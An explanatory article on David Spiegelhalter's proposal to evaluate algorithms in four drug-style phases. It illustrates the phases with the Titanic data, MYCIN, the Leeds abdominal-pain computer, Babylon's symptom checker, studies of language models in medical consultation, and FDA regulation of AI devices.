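# David Spiegelhalter's proposal to test algorithms in phases, as drugs are tested

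## The four phases and the reasons for them

The statistician David Spiegelhalter has proposed testing algorithms in a fixed sequence of phases, similar to the one used for drugs, in which each phase tests something the previous one could not. By algorithms he means chiefly systems that use data about a person to produce a prediction, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Drug companies first give a new compound to a few people to see whether it is safe, then to selected patients to see whether it has any effect and at what dose, and then to many patients in a randomised trial against the existing treatment. After the drug goes on sale, the companies and regulators keep watching for late side effects.

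Spiegelhalter is a British medical statistician who worked on diagnostic computers in the 1980s and later chaired a centre at Cambridge for communicating risk. He presented the scheme in December 2018, while president of the Royal Statistical Society, in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. He published a written version, *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, in the Harvard Data Science Review on January 31, 2020. Most of his examples are medical, but the article also covers criminal justice, including the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Britain used to estimate the risk that a person would reoffend. Critics strongly contest the reliability and fairness of such tools.

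### Claims about an algorithm and claims by it

The reasoning behind the scheme starts with the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a Kant scholar who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002. She holds that people who want science or public bodies to be trusted should demonstrate trustworthiness, which means deserving trust because their claims are reliable and others can check them. She thinks it is wrong to ask how to increase trust, because that question invites them to manipulate the audience. In *Don't Ask for Trust in Statistics. Earn It*, a later blog post for the UK's statistics regulator, Spiegelhalter writes that O'Neill's idea has had a huge influence on him, and that it puts the responsibility on the authority, not the public.

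O'Neill adds that disclosure alone is not enough, because information has to be accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable for the people who need it. A company that publishes its source code makes the code accessible, but few doctors could judge from it whether the program would help their patients, whereas they could judge the result of a fair test.

Spiegelhalter separates two kinds of claim that could be tested, those that developers make about an algorithm and those that the algorithm outputs. For example, GLADYS, a system from the 1980s, diagnosed gastrointestinal pain from a computerised interview. It began with a score of −8, which corresponded to a 30% prevalence of peptic ulcer. It then added points for evidence of an ulcer, such as 4 for pain that food relieved, and subtracted points for evidence against, such as 8 for a history of less than a year. In the case that Spiegelhalter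 showed at NeurIPS, the patient had 28 points in favour and 12 against, which gave a final score of 8, or a 68% probability of an ulcer.

If an algorithm gives a patient a 68% chance of having an ulcer, neither the patient nor the doctor can check that figure from the one case, because the patient either has an ulcer or does not. But they can check whether about 68 in 100 of the patients given that figure turn out to have an ulcer. The phases test claims like this about the algorithm, and a reader who accepts those claims has some reason to believe the output in a single case.

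Spiegelhalter also found a gap in the lists of principles for accountable algorithms that people were drawing up at the time. He quoted one with five headings: responsibility, auditability, accuracy, explainability and fairness. It omitted impact, meaning the benefits and harms that follow when people use the system. A developer could satisfy all five headings with a program that doctors ignore. Measuring accuracy more carefully would not expose this failure, because impact depends on the people around the program.

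### Setting algorithms beside drugs

| Phase | Drugs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety: first tests on human subjects | Digital testing: performance on stored cases |
| 2 | Proof of concept: efficacy and best use in selected subjects | Laboratory testing: comparison with human experts, and user testing |
| 3 | Randomised controlled trials against existing treatment in the clinic | Field testing: controlled trials of impact |
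| 4 | Surveillance after marketing, for long-term side effects | Routine use: monitoring for problems |

Spiegelhalter based the scheme on a 1994 paper on medical computing by Stead and colleagues, who matched the level of evaluation to a project's stage of development, so that teams would ask the questions about each version of a system that could be answered at that stage. Stead and colleagues also advised teams to break a complex project into modules and test each one rigorously, and to use qualitative studies where a definitive quantitative study was impractical. Spiegelhalter's contribution was to match such stages to the drug phases, which doctors and regulators already knew. The two schemes match only loosely at Phase 1, which involves people in drug testing but not in digital testing, so *Clinical deployment environments* compares offline tests on stored data with the pre-clinical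 stage of drug development.

### Phase 1: the Titanic as a test set

Spiegelhalter illustrated digital testing with a public database of 1,309 Titanic passengers, 39% of whom survived. The task, which he took from a popular online competition, is to use facts such as title, cabin class, fare and family size to predict who survived. He built each algorithm on a random 70% of the passengers and kept the other 30%, about 393 people, for testing. An algorithm that had only memorised its training cases would do badly on the test passengers.

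There are two obvious ways to keep score. Accuracy is the share of passengers for whom the more likely outcome, according to the algorithm, is what happened. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of test passengers, pᵢ is the predicted probability that passenger i survived, and yᵢ is 1 if the passenger survived and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Spiegelhalter's simple classification tree, which sorts passengers with a few yes-or-no questions, gives anyone with the title "Mr" a 16% chance of surviving. Each of these men adds 0.16², or about 0.03, to the sum if he died and 0.84², or about 0.71, if he lived. Karl Dahl, a 45-year-old joiner travelling alone in third class, was the most surprising survivor given the algorithms' predictions.

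| Method | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classification tree | 80.6% | 0.139 |
| Averaged neural network | 79.4% | 0.142 |
| Logistic regression | 78.9% | 0.146 |
| Random forest | 79.9% | 0.148 |
| Over-fitted classification tree | 80.6% | 0.150 |
| K-nearest-neighbour | 77.4% | 0.180 |
| 39% chance for everyone | 63.9% | 0.232 |

Predicting that everybody dies, the baseline in the bottom row, is right for 63.9% of the test passengers, so an accuracy in the high seventies is less impressive than it sounds. The two trees classify the same share of passengers correctly, but the over-fitted one, which relies on tiny differences in fare, has the worse Brier score because its probabilities are worse.

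Spiegelhalter separately checks calibration, which means that events given a probability of p happen about a fraction p of the time. If a forecast of p is right, the squared error will be (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages p(1 − p). Averaging p(1 − p) over all the passengers gives the Brier score, or mean squared error, expected if the algorithm is perfectly calibrated. An algorithm whose actual score is clearly worse than this is overconfident. The random forest and the k-nearest-neighbour method both failed this check badly, while the simple tree was well calibrated.

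The simple tree predicted 80.6% of the 393 passengers' outcomes correctly, compared with 78.9% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. That lead of 317 to 310 may be too small to show that the tree is the better algorithm. Both methods made predictions for the same passengers, so only the passengers on whom they disagreed can reveal a difference in accuracy. A net lead of seven would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only if they disagreed on about a dozen passengers or fewer.

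Spiegelhalter used the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in the algorithms' ranking. He drew a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, so some passengers appeared more than once and others not at all. He ranked the algorithms on that sample, then repeated the whole process thousands of times. The simple tree came first in 63% of the samples, the averaged neural network in 23% and the random forest in 8%. He and colleagues had done something similar in the 1990s for league tables of fertility clinics, where the order also depended a good deal on chance.

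The 63% applies only to these particular fitted algorithms. To test whether trees as a method beat neural networks on such data, researchers would have to resample the training passengers too and rebuild every algorithm each time. The warning matters for public competitions such as the Titanic contest, which had over 59,000 entries by 2018. With that many entries, the leader has very probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

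### Phase 2: MYCIN and its judges

Predictions about Titanic passengers can be checked against a known outcome, since each passenger either lived or died. In much of medicine there is no agreed correct answer because competent doctors disagree about what should be done, and laboratory testing can help in such cases. Spiegelhalter's example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They did not know who had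 written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. This blinding corrected a flaw in an earlier evaluation of MYCIN, which had been hard to interpret partly because the judges knew what they were judging.

The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions for a lethal infection acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, with a range from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student managed 30%. Spiegelhalter pointed out that the judges rejected more than 30% of the recommendations from the computer and the clinicians alike. In one case, no program could have satisfied all eight judges. MYCIN prescribed penicillin, which four of them had chosen themselves, but the other four wanted a second drug with it and marked the prescription unacceptable.

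The result also depends on how the prescriptions are judged. Yu and colleagues checked whether each one would have worked against the microbe later found to be responsible. MYCIN passed in all ten cases, but so did the faculty member whose prescriptions the judges rated lowest. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was 52 acceptable ratings to 50, out of 80 each, and all the ratings came from the same ten patients. This is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

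The team used ten cases because the judges could not reasonably handle more, and it chose hard and varied ones. More routine cases would probably have brought more agreement. The choice of cases is a persistent weakness of laboratory tests, and critics raised it in 2018 against Babylon, a company that had compared its diagnostic chatbot with doctors. Yu and colleagues wrote that MYCIN's acceptability to doctors, effect on patient care, cost and legal implications were still open questions, and they called for studies in a clinical setting.

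The second half of Phase 2 is trying the system out on users. Spiegelhalter's own group did a lot of this with Predict, a website that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery under different treatments. The group first did digital testing, checking the model, which is based on data from 3,700 women, against three independent data sets. It then tested and revised the interface over many rounds so that the website could present the same estimate to patients and professionals as a short verbal gist, charts, text or the underlying mathematics. Spiegelhalter wants developers to test their explanations too, since an explanation can confuse or mislead. In practice, developers may not follow the phases strictly in order. Predict already had about 30,000 users a month when the group was starting a Phase 3 trial of adding information about side effects.

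### Phase 3: what to randomise

A field test measures what changes when people have the algorithm at work. *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* divides this into steps: whether clinicians use the system or work around it, whether using it ever changes their decisions, and, only if it does, whether patients are better off. The commentary calls drug-style trials of decision support "devilishly complex". Doctors know when a computer is giving them advice, so a trial can't disguise it the way a drug trial can with an identical dummy pill.

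One of the three designs Spiegelhalter listed is a simple randomised trial, which randomly assigns each patient to care with or without the algorithm, much as web companies run A/B tests on their pages. This works well when each person encounters the system separately, but badly when one doctor sees patients in both arms, because the doctor learns from the algorithm's advice and applies the lesson to patients who were supposed to be treated without it. Trialists call this contamination, and it tends to shrink the measured difference between the arms.

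Cluster randomisation deals with contamination by assigning whole groups, such as all the patients of one doctor or one team, to the same arm. Spiegelhalter had seen it in a trial of a computer for diagnosing abdominal pain, which randomised junior doctors. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than an independent one would. The standard correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between patients within a cluster. With 50 doctors, 100 patients each and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 5,000 patients provide about as much information as 840 independent ones. Researchers who leave out the correction risk reporting effects that do not exist.

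The third design, the stepped wedge, suits an organisation that plans to give everyone the algorithm eventually. All the clusters start without it, then adopt it at staggered dates in random order until all of them have it. The design also suits a period when other things are changing. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any other improvement over those months would look like an effect of the algorithm. In a stepped wedge, some clusters still lack the algorithm while others have it, so the analyst can estimate the trend and adjust for it.

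Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, designed such a trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, and cited Spiegelhalter's phases as their reason for going beyond predictive performance. Their algorithm scores hospital inpatients from 0 to 100 on their need for palliative care. Each working day an operator sends the 12 patients with the greatest need to the palliative team, which decides whether to suggest a referral to the patient's own doctors. The plan had 12 nursing units cross over during five periods of 75 days, with no unit using the system in the first period and all of them using it in the last. Each new period began with two weeks for staff to get used to the change. The main analysis was a regression:

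log(consultation rate) = μ + unit effect + β × (algorithm in use) + period effect + log(time on the unit)

The unit effect accounts for some nursing units consistently calling in palliative care more than others. In the team's simulations, the rates ranged from 9.2% to 20.8% of patients before any intervention. The period effect accounts for the trend over time, and β is the algorithm's effect after both adjustments. The team expected at least an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise in the consultation rate.

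The main outcome was the time until a palliative care consultation. A good result would therefore show that the algorithm changed what the hospital did, but not that patients suffered less. Secondary outcomes, such as emergency visits and readmissions, come closer to measuring suffering.

The opposite omission seems to be more common. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites a survey of 41 randomised trials of medical algorithms, 93% of which looked only at clinical or policy outcomes and did not analyse the model's errors. When such a trial finds no benefit, readers cannot tell whether the predictions were wrong or staff disregarded good ones, and the two failures need very different remedies.

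### Phase 4: heart age

Spiegelhalter borrowed three requirements for routine use from Ted Shortliffe, a pioneer of medical computing. Those in charge of a system should keep its knowledge current, look out for near-misses so that they can improve the product, and design it to fail safely. The "heart age" calculator, a project Spiegelhalter's own group contributed to, shows most clearly why success in a trial is not enough.

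Heart age expresses a person's risk of heart disease and stroke as an age. Write R(a, x) for the risk at age a with risk factors x, such as blood pressure and smoking. A person's heart age is the age h at which someone with healthy factors x₀ would run the same risk:

R(h, x₀) = R(a, x)

A 50-year-old smoker might have the same cardiovascular risk as a healthy 60-year-old, and would get a heart age of 60. This is meant to motivate people more than hearing that they have, say, an 8% risk over ten years.

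A trial by Lopez-Gonzalez, Aguilo, Frontera and colleagues supported the idea. They randomly assigned 3,153 people to conventional medical advice, advice with a percentage risk score, or advice with their heart age. After twelve months, calculated risk had fallen in both informed groups compared with the conventional group, and it had fallen further in the heart age group. The researchers measured risk scores rather than heart attacks, but this is still strong evidence for a way of presenting a number, and stronger than the evidence for most algorithms.

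The calculator was then released to the British public, and 2.9 million people used it in three days. Many were furious. A BBC producer complained of being told about raised risk factors despite having none, and a general practitioner and two mathematics professors sent Spiegelhalter comments with swear words that he had to mask with asterisks when he showed them. He traced the anger to two features. The first was that nearly everyone came out older than their real age. This follows largely from the definition, which compares users with a person whose risk factors are all healthy, since most people fall short on at least one. The second was that the calculator ignored exercise, which fit people thought unfair. The underlying regression used the records of 2.3 million people in a general practice database, which did not cover physical fitness.

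The trial could hardly have caught this. Its participants received their heart age in a study where researchers measured them at the start and again a year later, whereas the public saw the number on a screen. The trial's percentage score was calibrated to the Spanish population, and the calculator used by the British public had its own equation. The trial therefore supports showing people their risk as an age, but its support for this particular calculator is less certain. The complaints do not prove that the calculator did harm, since annoyed people may still have had their blood pressure checked. Spiegelhalter nevertheless took them seriously enough to say that exercise would be added to the model. That meant finding data missing from the original records and fitting a new equation, which would need its own digital testing.

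## The abdominal pain computer and symptom-checking chatbots

A computer program for diagnosing abdominal pain was often wrong and doctors often ignored it, yet the hospitals that installed it reported better care. The heart age calculator had nearly the opposite history, doing well in a trial and then annoying the public. Researchers tested the abdominal pain program at every phase between 1971 and 1993, long before Spiegelhalter drew up his scheme, and he worked on two of the studies.

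### A program that did best at home

F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built the program for patients who come to hospital with sudden abdominal pain. Doctors have to decide quickly whether such a patient has a condition like appendicitis, in which the appendix can burst without surgery, or "non-specific" pain, which has no apparent cause and usually settles. About half of the patients in the Leeds study had non-specific pain, which surgery could not help.

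For each disease, the program took the share of stored patients who had it and multiplied this by the share of those patients who had each symptom that the doctor had recorded. It then rescaled the results so that the probabilities of all the diseases added up to 100%:

P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptom₁ | disease) × P(symptom₂ | disease) × …

This method, called naive Bayes, is exact only if symptoms occur independently among patients with the same disease. Suppose appendicitis and non-specific pain start out equally likely, and two symptoms, each four times as common in appendicitis, always occur together. The correct probability of appendicitis is then 80%, but the program counts the same evidence twice and gives 94%. Errors of this kind push a program's probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

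During 1971 the Leeds team entered into its diagnostic program what the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, had found on first seeing each of 304 patients. The surgeons did not see the output, so it could not affect anyone's care. In Spiegelhalter's terms this was a laboratory test, although the patients were real. The program's leading diagnosis matched the final one in 279 patients (91.8%), compared with 242 (79.6%) for the most senior clinician who saw each case. The program misclassified non-specific pain as appendicitis six times, compared with 27 times for the senior clinicians.

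Other hospitals could not match the Leeds result. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The Leeds result probably owed a good deal to its setting. The developers had run the test in their own surgical unit, using data from a few registrars, on patients whom other doctors had already chosen to admit. A program like this depends on how doctors question and examine patients, so a test in one hospital also measures the skill of those doctors.

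### Before and after the computer

By the time Sutton published, a much larger study had reported that the program improved care. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before the program was installed with 12,662 seen afterwards, in eight British centres. De Dombal and Spiegelhalter were co-authors.

| Outcome | Before | After |
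|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already burst, among appendicitis patients | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Errors that delayed urgent surgery or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be chance (p = 0.34), but the other improvements are too large for that. However, the computer was introduced alongside other changes that could have contributed to them. Doctors also got structured forms for recording symptoms, some got feedback on their performance, and several centres hired an assistant to run the system. The doctors also knew that someone was now checking their diagnoses. The hospitals improved by similar amounts, which makes a local coincidence unlikely but does not show how much of the improvement was due to the computer itself.

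Part of the gain in accuracy also came from how the researchers counted. They scored a missing diagnosis as wrong, and the share of cases in which the first doctor made no diagnosis fell from 14% before installation to a few per cent afterwards. A junior doctor who wrote "non-specific pain" instead of leaving a blank would often have been right, because that diagnosis was so common.

The study partly separated the computer's effect from that of the forms and feedback. In four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that used forms alone, forms with a computer, forms with feedback, or all three. With forms alone, the first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Where doctors also had a computer, it reached 64.8%. In a regression, the forms and the computer accounted for about equal shares of the improvement. Adams and colleagues wrote that the computer was only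 part of a package, which had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work correctly.

### The London trial

One of the surgeons in that study, J. Wellwood of Whipps Cross Hospital in London, published a closer analysis with Johannessen and Spiegelhalter in 1992. It covered 5,193 patients over 29 months. Spiegelhalter described it at NeurIPS as a cluster-randomised trial of 40 junior doctors. Twelve worked as usual, twelve filled in a form that required an initial diagnosis, eight had the form and the computer, and eight had both plus feedback on their performance.

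The computer was right in only 64% of cases. It was right less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis, but 82% of the time when it diagnosed non-specific pain. Doctors found it very clumsy. They completed the forms in 65% of cases and used the computer in 50%, and the result was ready in time in only 39%. The computer very rarely corrected a wrong initial diagnosis. Yet among patients with non-specific pain, admissions and surgery both fell by more than 45%.

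Spiegelhalter attributed the benefits of this "fairly useless system" to its effect on junior doctors. More of them correctly diagnosed non-specific pain at the first examination, so they sent more of these patients home, which avoided needless operations. He said the forms and the computer changed the culture of the department by encouraging junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. The fall in missing diagnoses in the 1986 study fits this explanation well.

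The baseline for the fall of more than 45% is uncertain. Whipps Cross supplied 5,194 patients to the 1986 study, one more than the London total, so the two papers probably describe the same patients. In the 1986 count, 31% of them came from the period before the computers were installed, close to the 30% of doctors who served as controls in London. Adams and colleagues also don't mention any doctors who worked without forms after the computers arrived. If the controls were the doctors employed before installation, the fall of more than 45% is another before-and-after comparison, and only the comparisons among the other three groups avoid that weakness. The 1986 paper also reports a smaller fall, of about a third, for the hospital as a whole, where admissions for non-specific pain went from 28.8% to 18.9% of those who came in.

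### What a trial of a package can show

A hospital manager deciding whether to install the whole package needs to know its overall effect, which a comparison with usual care can measure even if nobody understands the mechanism. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm. A manager who read the London result as proof of a good diagnostic program might buy a faster computer, drop the tedious forms and lose most of the benefit.

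Estimating the computer's share requires comparing doctors who had only the form with doctors who had both the form and the computer. This comparison still captures more than the effect of the advice, because doctors who expect to type in their findings may examine patients more carefully. Isolating the effect of the advice would require another group of doctors who entered the same data and got nothing back.

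The London trial was too small to settle the question in any case. Each doctor saw about 130 patients. With a correlation of 0.05 between patients of the same doctor, the roughly 1,040 patients of eight doctors provide about as much information as 140 independent ones. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2025 trial of advice from a language model, was also randomised by clinician, but it had 52 clusters in one arm and 51 in the other.

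*Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a review of the existing studies, credited much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback, and advised researchers to work on those instead of the computer. That advice probably goes too far. In the 1986 study, doctors with a computer diagnosed more accurately than doctors with forms alone, and the program was right in 68% of the cases entered into it, compared with 46% for junior doctors before. A program that can't help a senior surgeon may still help a beginner at night. But Sutton's criticisms of poor trial design apply to the evidence on both sides, and the case for the forms is stronger, since they seem to have helped even where the computer hardly did.

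### Two districts out of seven

Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, followed seven health districts in north-west England that introduced a computer diagnosis system on trial in 1987. Despite good results elsewhere, only two still used it in the routine management of patients after twelve months. Interviews with managers, consultants and clerical staff pointed to a lack of support from consultants, the negative attitude of junior doctors and too little clerical help.

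These problems were not faults in the algorithm, and the earlier study had partly hidden them. In the 1986 centres, doctors ran the computer themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where the researchers encouraged them to, and an assistant on site ran it in another 29.6%. After that study, 94% of the users who replied to a survey wanted the system to be more widely available. But a district that installed the software without the assistant did not have the system the researchers had tested.

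### Babylon and Doctor B

Symptom checkers give their output straight to the patient instead of to a doctor. The one made by Babylon, a British company, asked users about their symptoms, listed possible causes and recommended one of six actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. It too was Bayesian, and took its probabilities from epidemiological data and medical experts' estimates.

Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, tested Babylon against seven general practitioners, which makes this a Phase 2 study. Other doctors wrote 100 case descriptions, and general practitioners played the patients in mock consultations. Babylon assessed all 100 cases, and each doctor assessed between 47 and 78. Recall is the share of cases in which the list of possible diagnoses included the right one. Precision is the share of the listed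 diagnoses that were right. The F1 score is a kind of average of the two.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| Average of seven doctors | 83.9% | 43.6% | 57.0% |
| Doctor B | 64.1% | 36.8% | 46.7% |
| Average without Doctor B | 87.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |

That November the Lancet published a critique, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018). Spiegelhalter summarised its objections as the selection of cases, the influence of one poor doctor and the lack of statistical testing.

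The doctor who performed poorly was Doctor B, who also saw the most cases. Coiera (2018), one of the critics, had pointed out in an earlier commentary, *Paper Review*, that without Doctor B the humans beat Babylon on every diagnostic measure, though on precision the margin is only 0.3 points. Leaving out Doctor B does more damage to the claim about quality. Three doctors rated the lists of diagnoses without knowing who had produced them. Razzaki and colleagues called Babylon's lists comparable in quality because, for two of the raters, its score fell within the range of the doctors' scores. In both cases Doctor B had the lowest score, and the other six doctors all scored higher than Babylon. The third rater scored Babylon below all seven doctors.

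Babylon's safety result is more robust. The main judge considered 97.0% of its recommendations urgent enough, compared with 93.1% for the doctors, and leaving out Doctor B raises the doctors' figure only to 93.7%. But statistical testing matters here because Babylon's figure is based on three unsafe recommendations in 100 cases. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 91% to 99%, which includes the doctors' average.

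No calculation can correct for how the cases were selected. Every case described a condition that Babylon's system already covered, and the doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the system's list so that the raters could not tell the doctors' answers from the system's. Coiera added that some of the people playing patients worked for Babylon and might have known how to present information in a way that suited the system. When Razzaki and colleagues reweighted the cases by how common each disease is, Babylon's recall rose to 97.9%, but Doctor A's fell from 80.9% to 52.0%, largely because of one missed diagnosis. Results that depend so heavily on a single case do not support ranking either the system or the doctors higher.

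Critics could find all this because Babylon had published its methods and each doctor's results. Spiegelhalter noted that they praised the company for carrying out the studies and for the quality of its software, and that they asked for further phased evaluation. The company responded to some of the criticism in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), a journal version of the same study. The paper added confidence intervals for the doctors' averages and cited the Lancet critique in support of testing in sequence, from observational studies through randomised trials to monitoring in routine use.

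By then the phases were already out of order. According to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, the company counted more than 1.7 million uses of its symptom checker. The version in the 2018 study had not yet been released, so the published results did not describe the product people were using.

### When members of the public ask the questions

Language models have since taken over much of this work, though they were not built for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Many of them wanted to know whether to see a doctor.

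Doctors played the patients in Babylon's study, and they knew which facts mattered. Bean and colleagues instead gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public in a randomised study. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that study identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The first figure comes from digital testing and the second from user testing, the second half of Phase 2. Although the study was randomised, it was not a field test, because participants worked from set scenarios instead of their own illnesses.

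A gap of 60 points must come from the conversation, since the models were the same. A user may leave out the decisive symptom, the model may fail to ask about it, or the user may overlook the right answer in a long reply. Later work suggests that the models are part of the problem. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested language models and resident physicians on 60 difficult cases, using the same simulated patient and allowing up to 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. The residents were right in 48% of the cases and the models in 27%, and the residents needed about seven turns, compared with twelve for the models. The models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the comparison with doctors may be out of date. But the study shows that models can lose accuracy when they have to extract the facts themselves, even from a patient who answers every question.

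Patients also need to know how urgently to seek care, not just what condition they have. *CARE-Bench* reports that in a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, the advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so confusion among users could not explain these errors. Hua and colleagues add that in borderline cases the advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

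Hua and colleagues then ran a small experiment in July 2026 on newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that each open with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, a patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient takes insulin for diabetes and has skipped injections, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. The models gave home-care advice in 9 of 12 first replies, before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication.

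The researchers repeated the cases with the same models but added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. None of the 12 first replies now gave premature advice, and 10 of the 12 conversations contained a summary. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. Like the forms at Whipps Cross, the instruction improved the first encounter by imposing an order on it.

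The experiment used four cases and ran each once per model and condition, so it can show that such behaviour occurs but not how often. The simulated patients also kept writing no matter what the model replied, whereas a real patient might read the advice about bland food, close the chat and go to bed.

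## How medical AI is tested and regulated

In the United States, a company must show in controlled trials that a new drug works before selling it, while for a diagnostic algorithm it usually has to show only that the product resembles something already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both, but it treats medical AI as a device, and Congress wrote different rules for devices.

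According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices fall into the middle of three risk classes. They reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. This requires some testing but usually not a clinical trial. A novel device of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence. Some software needs no FDA review, such as certain programs that give doctors recommendations and let them check the reasons for themselves.

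The latest full count is in Alshahrani's *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). By the end of June 2026 the FDA had listed 1,614 authorisations, of which 1,553 (96.2%) went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. New versions of a product are counted separately, so the number of distinct devices is closer to 1,200. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines that include some AI. Alshahrani also cites earlier work that found the chain of equivalent devices often leads back to one without AI.

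### How much evidence the devices have

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device authorised by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of them (2.5%). Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices.

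These figures are probably too low. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed one that began after clearance or took place abroad. They also call all 34 trials prospective, meaning the investigators planned the study before collecting the data, but elsewhere they class four of them as retrospective.

Other counts include any clinical study of a device and still find few trials. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, in which 8% of the investigations were prospective and 2% were randomised. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 radiology devices and found prospective testing for 33 (5%) and human-in-the-loop testing for 56 (8%). In Spiegelhalter's terms, most of these products seem to have gone on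 sale with Phase 1 evidence.

It is harder to say whether thin evidence leads to worse products. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. But there were only 43 recalls, and devices that combine software with hardware had far more than software alone. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each figure was much larger than the difference between them.

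The link between recalls and problems of use looks stronger. Of the 31 devices that people had reportedly used wrongly or in unexpected ways, 12 were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. Some of those reports may describe the same fault that led to the recall, so they may not be independent warnings. But a test on stored cases could not have revealed such problems, because it has no users.

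### Approving updates in advance

A developer may retrain an algorithm every few months, whereas a drug remains the same molecule after approval. Device law generally requires a new submission for a significant change. In 2022 Congress allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

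A company that sells software for flagging strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it each year, test every version on the same 2,000 stored scans, and release a version only if it misses no more strokes and raises no more false alarms than the last one. Extending the software to tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application. The plan is useful because it commits the company to repeating the digital test with every update. But after enough attempts on the same scans, a version may pass by luck, as in the Titanic contest, so a careful plan would keep adding new scans. The plan also would not show whether doctors had begun to rely on the software too much.

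Chatbots are even harder to test, because nobody can list in advance what users will type. The Congressional Research Service knew of no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised by June 2026. That August, the FDA asked for comments on an approach inspired by how doctors are trained. A product would first be tested on benchmarks, then go through "clinical confirmation", and then be monitored in use. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency would evaluate the finished product, not just the underlying model.

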